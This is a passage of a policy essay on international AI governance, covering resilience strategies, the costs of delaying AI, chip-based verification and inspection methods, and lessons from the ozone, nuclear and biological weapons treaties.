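Even supporters of deterrence see it as a route to agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will accept inspections once they fear sabotage, while supporters of cooperation would start with talks. Both approaches depend on reliable information about what rivals are building.

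### Preparing for accidents

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an enemy's AI-assisted weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The strategy doesn't require agreement on the probability of a catastrophe. Better disease surveillance, for instance, would help against a natural pandemic or a laboratory accident as well as an attack planned with AI.

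In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects frequent AI accidents, partly because of the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complicated, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail no matter what people do. He argues that a country that handles accidents well could overtake one that gets advanced AI first. Suppose the leader gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents. A second country that starts two years later and also gains 100 a year, but loses only 20, would catch up eight years after the leader started.

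Resilience offers limited protection against catastrophe. The accidents Jackson and a colleague described in earlier work could cost billions of dollars, but he says they all fall well below a national or global catastrophe. Stockpiles and backup systems would be little help if a country lost control of its institutions to AI, and the country couldn't recover from that loss. The example also assumes that the leader doesn't use its eight years to stop the second country from catching up.

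But resilience might make a race less likely. If a country could survive coming second, it would have less reason to cut corners to come first, just as lower enmity makes rivals more careful in the race models. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance between rivals. A government can build defences while it negotiates limits.

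Some who prefer defences to limits also object that limits concentrate power. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hands-off camp that makes this argument against chip controls. If only approved companies could buy large numbers of chips, those companies and the officials who approved them would have great influence over everyone else. This is a serious drawback, though a race also concentrates power, because few companies can afford to train frontier models. A rule that covered only the largest training runs would not restrict most developers.

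### How an agreement could make things worse

If advanced AI could save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. Steinhardt's historical data suggest a chance of about 0.2% a year that some catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would halve that chance as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then add 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Suppose also that AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year. A one-year delay would then mean another 6 million deaths, the same number expected from a 0.75% chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people.

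On these assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by more than about 0.85 percentage points. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put that chance at 2.13% by 2100, so the delay would have to remove 40% of the risk. The median AI specialist put it at 12%, so removing 7% of the risk would be enough. Two people who agree on what fraction of the risk a delay would remove can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to have one.

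The comparison counts only deaths and ignores future generations, who would also lose if humanity died out. An agreement could reduce the harm from delay by limiting only the most dangerous work. Doctors could keep using existing models, and companies could keep improving specialised ones.

Limits could also cause a sudden jump when they end. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year, and developers keep buying chips during a three-year freeze. They could then train a model with 64 times as much computing power as before. If researchers also made training three times as efficient each year, the effective jump would be about 1,700-fold, and nobody would have studied the systems in between. A real freeze would probably discourage investment in chips, making the jump smaller. Governments could reduce it further by raising the limit in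 steps, with time for testing after each one.

Some people propose ending the race by merging the leading developers into one international project. That would remove the pressure to be first, but it would also remove competitors who might notice the project's mistakes, and whoever ran it could become extremely powerful. An authority that only inspected other developers would have much less power than one that built the systems itself. I think this is a strong reason to prefer common limits on several developers to a single project.

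A government might also sign an agreement and continue development in a secret military laboratory, which could not invite outsiders to investigate an accident as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose that ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is about 9.6%. If an agreement stopped nine of them and the tenth continued in secret, the world would still be safer unless secrecy raised that developer's risk almost tenfold. If there were only two developers and the agreement stopped one, about doubling the other's risk would cancel the benefit.

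### What inspectors could check

Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the first signatories in July included senior executives. Leicht and Singer write that companies would first have to agree on what to measure. They could limit what models can do, how much computing power developers use, or how developers divide that power between serving customers and building new systems.

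Computer chips are the easiest thing to count, because frontier AI needs large numbers of advanced ones and few companies can make them. Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and follow it to a data centre. They could also get evidence of a chip's location by sending it a coded message from a server in a known place. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This would expose many smuggled chips, but would not show what the chips were doing.

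*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers ways to find data centres that a country has not declared. Satellites can look for buildings that give off a lot of heat, and suppliers' records can show who bought specialised equipment. Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites and search for hidden rooms. At declared sites, cameras could help show that nobody had removed or altered the chips.

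To check a training run, inspectors need to know what the chips computed. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors could repeat short stretches of it to see whether the records matched the snapshots. They could check a random sample of chips. If 1% of declared chips were doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

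Evaluators embedded in companies, like those Amodei proposed, could find out things that chips don't reveal, such as whether a company had ignored a warning. Whistleblowers could report work that the company hid from the evaluators.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical solutions for verification were not yet feasible, but that physical access, such as visits to data centres, could often replace them. If a government refused such visits, its rivals would have to wait for technology that may take years to develop. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which seems sensible even if the two countries never agree on limits.

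Secrecy is a major obstacle because inspectors who can read a company's records might steal its methods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters of chips and designing the visits to protect trade secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI to help with inspections. An AI inspector that could report only "yes" or "no" would reveal far less than a human inspector, but both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

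Even good inspectors could miss a lot. Checking a random sample of declared chips would not reveal undeclared ones. Reinforcement learning can look much like ordinary use, because a large part of it is running the model to produce answers. Inspectors may also overlook a better training method, which could exist only in a few researchers' notes until someone uses it.

### Cheaper training and smaller targets

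Verification gets harder as training gets cheaper. Let N be the number of chips a dangerous training run needs today, D the size of the smallest hidden cluster that inspectors can reliably find, and g the factor by which the number of chips needed falls each year. The time until someone could do the training in a cluster too small to find is

T = ln(N/D) / ln(g)

If N is 100,000, D is 1,000 and g is 3, inspectors have about 4.2 years. Learning to find clusters half as large would give them only about eight more months. Reducing g from 3 to 2 would give them nearly two and a half more years.

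Nobody knows the right value of g for dangerous abilities. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 13 each year. If g were also 13, inspectors would have less than two years. But Roodman and Bye measured the cost of using models, and the cost of training may not fall as quickly.

An agreement based on counting chips is therefore mainly a way to gain time. It would last longer if it also slowed research into more efficient training, though governments would find such a limit hard to define and even harder to enforce. Developers can also spread training over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that this would weaken inspections for large clusters, but that whistleblowers and records of who owns each chip could still work.

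The formula applies to a system that is dangerous at today's level of ability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the most capable systems may continue to need enormous data centres. Inspectors might therefore be able to monitor these systems for many years after they had lost track of less capable ones, and society would need other defences against the less capable systems.

### Three treaties

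The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040. Few companies made the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, scientists detected the increase in air measurements and traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

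The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, has worked fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American protection also helped, by giving countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own. Bomb material is hard to make, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries don't divert it from civilian use. But they missed a secret programme in Iraq before 1991 because they mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

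The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. In the 1990s negotiators tried to add verification, but American drug companies lobbied against it because they feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. The convention has still helped make biological weapons disreputable, and no government now admits to having them.

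| Feature | Ozone chemicals | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few suppliers of something essential | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for advanced chips |
| Outsiders can detect cheating | Yes, in the air | Often | Rarely | Large data centres, but not small ones |
| Countries can give it up cheaply | Yes, with substitutes | Only if they feel safe without it | Mostly | No |
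| Civilian and dangerous uses look alike | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of staying outside | Trade restrictions | Sanctions, sometimes | Very little | Chip controls could provide one |

The Montreal Protocol was cheap to comply with because companies could replace one refrigerant with another and keep their customers. AI has no equivalent substitute, since nobody can offer a safe system that does everything a frontier model does. Governments could still copy the protocol's rewards for joining, for example by letting members buy advanced chips and sharing the medical benefits of AI with them.

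The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more useful model for controlling chips and conducting inspections than for the political terms of an AI agreement. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring them. Most countries accepted this, but China would be unlikely to accept an AI agreement that placed it in the restricted group. An agreement between the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, would have to look more like the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for decades, and arms agreements in the early 1970s relied on satellites and other distant monitoring. Under the 1987 treaty, each side let the other's inspectors visit its bases, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles in total.

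The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. Missiles changed so little over those three decades that inspectors still knew what to look for. An AI agreement would need new definitions every year or so. As dangerous models needed fewer chips, inspections would also become more like searching for a biological weapons laboratory.
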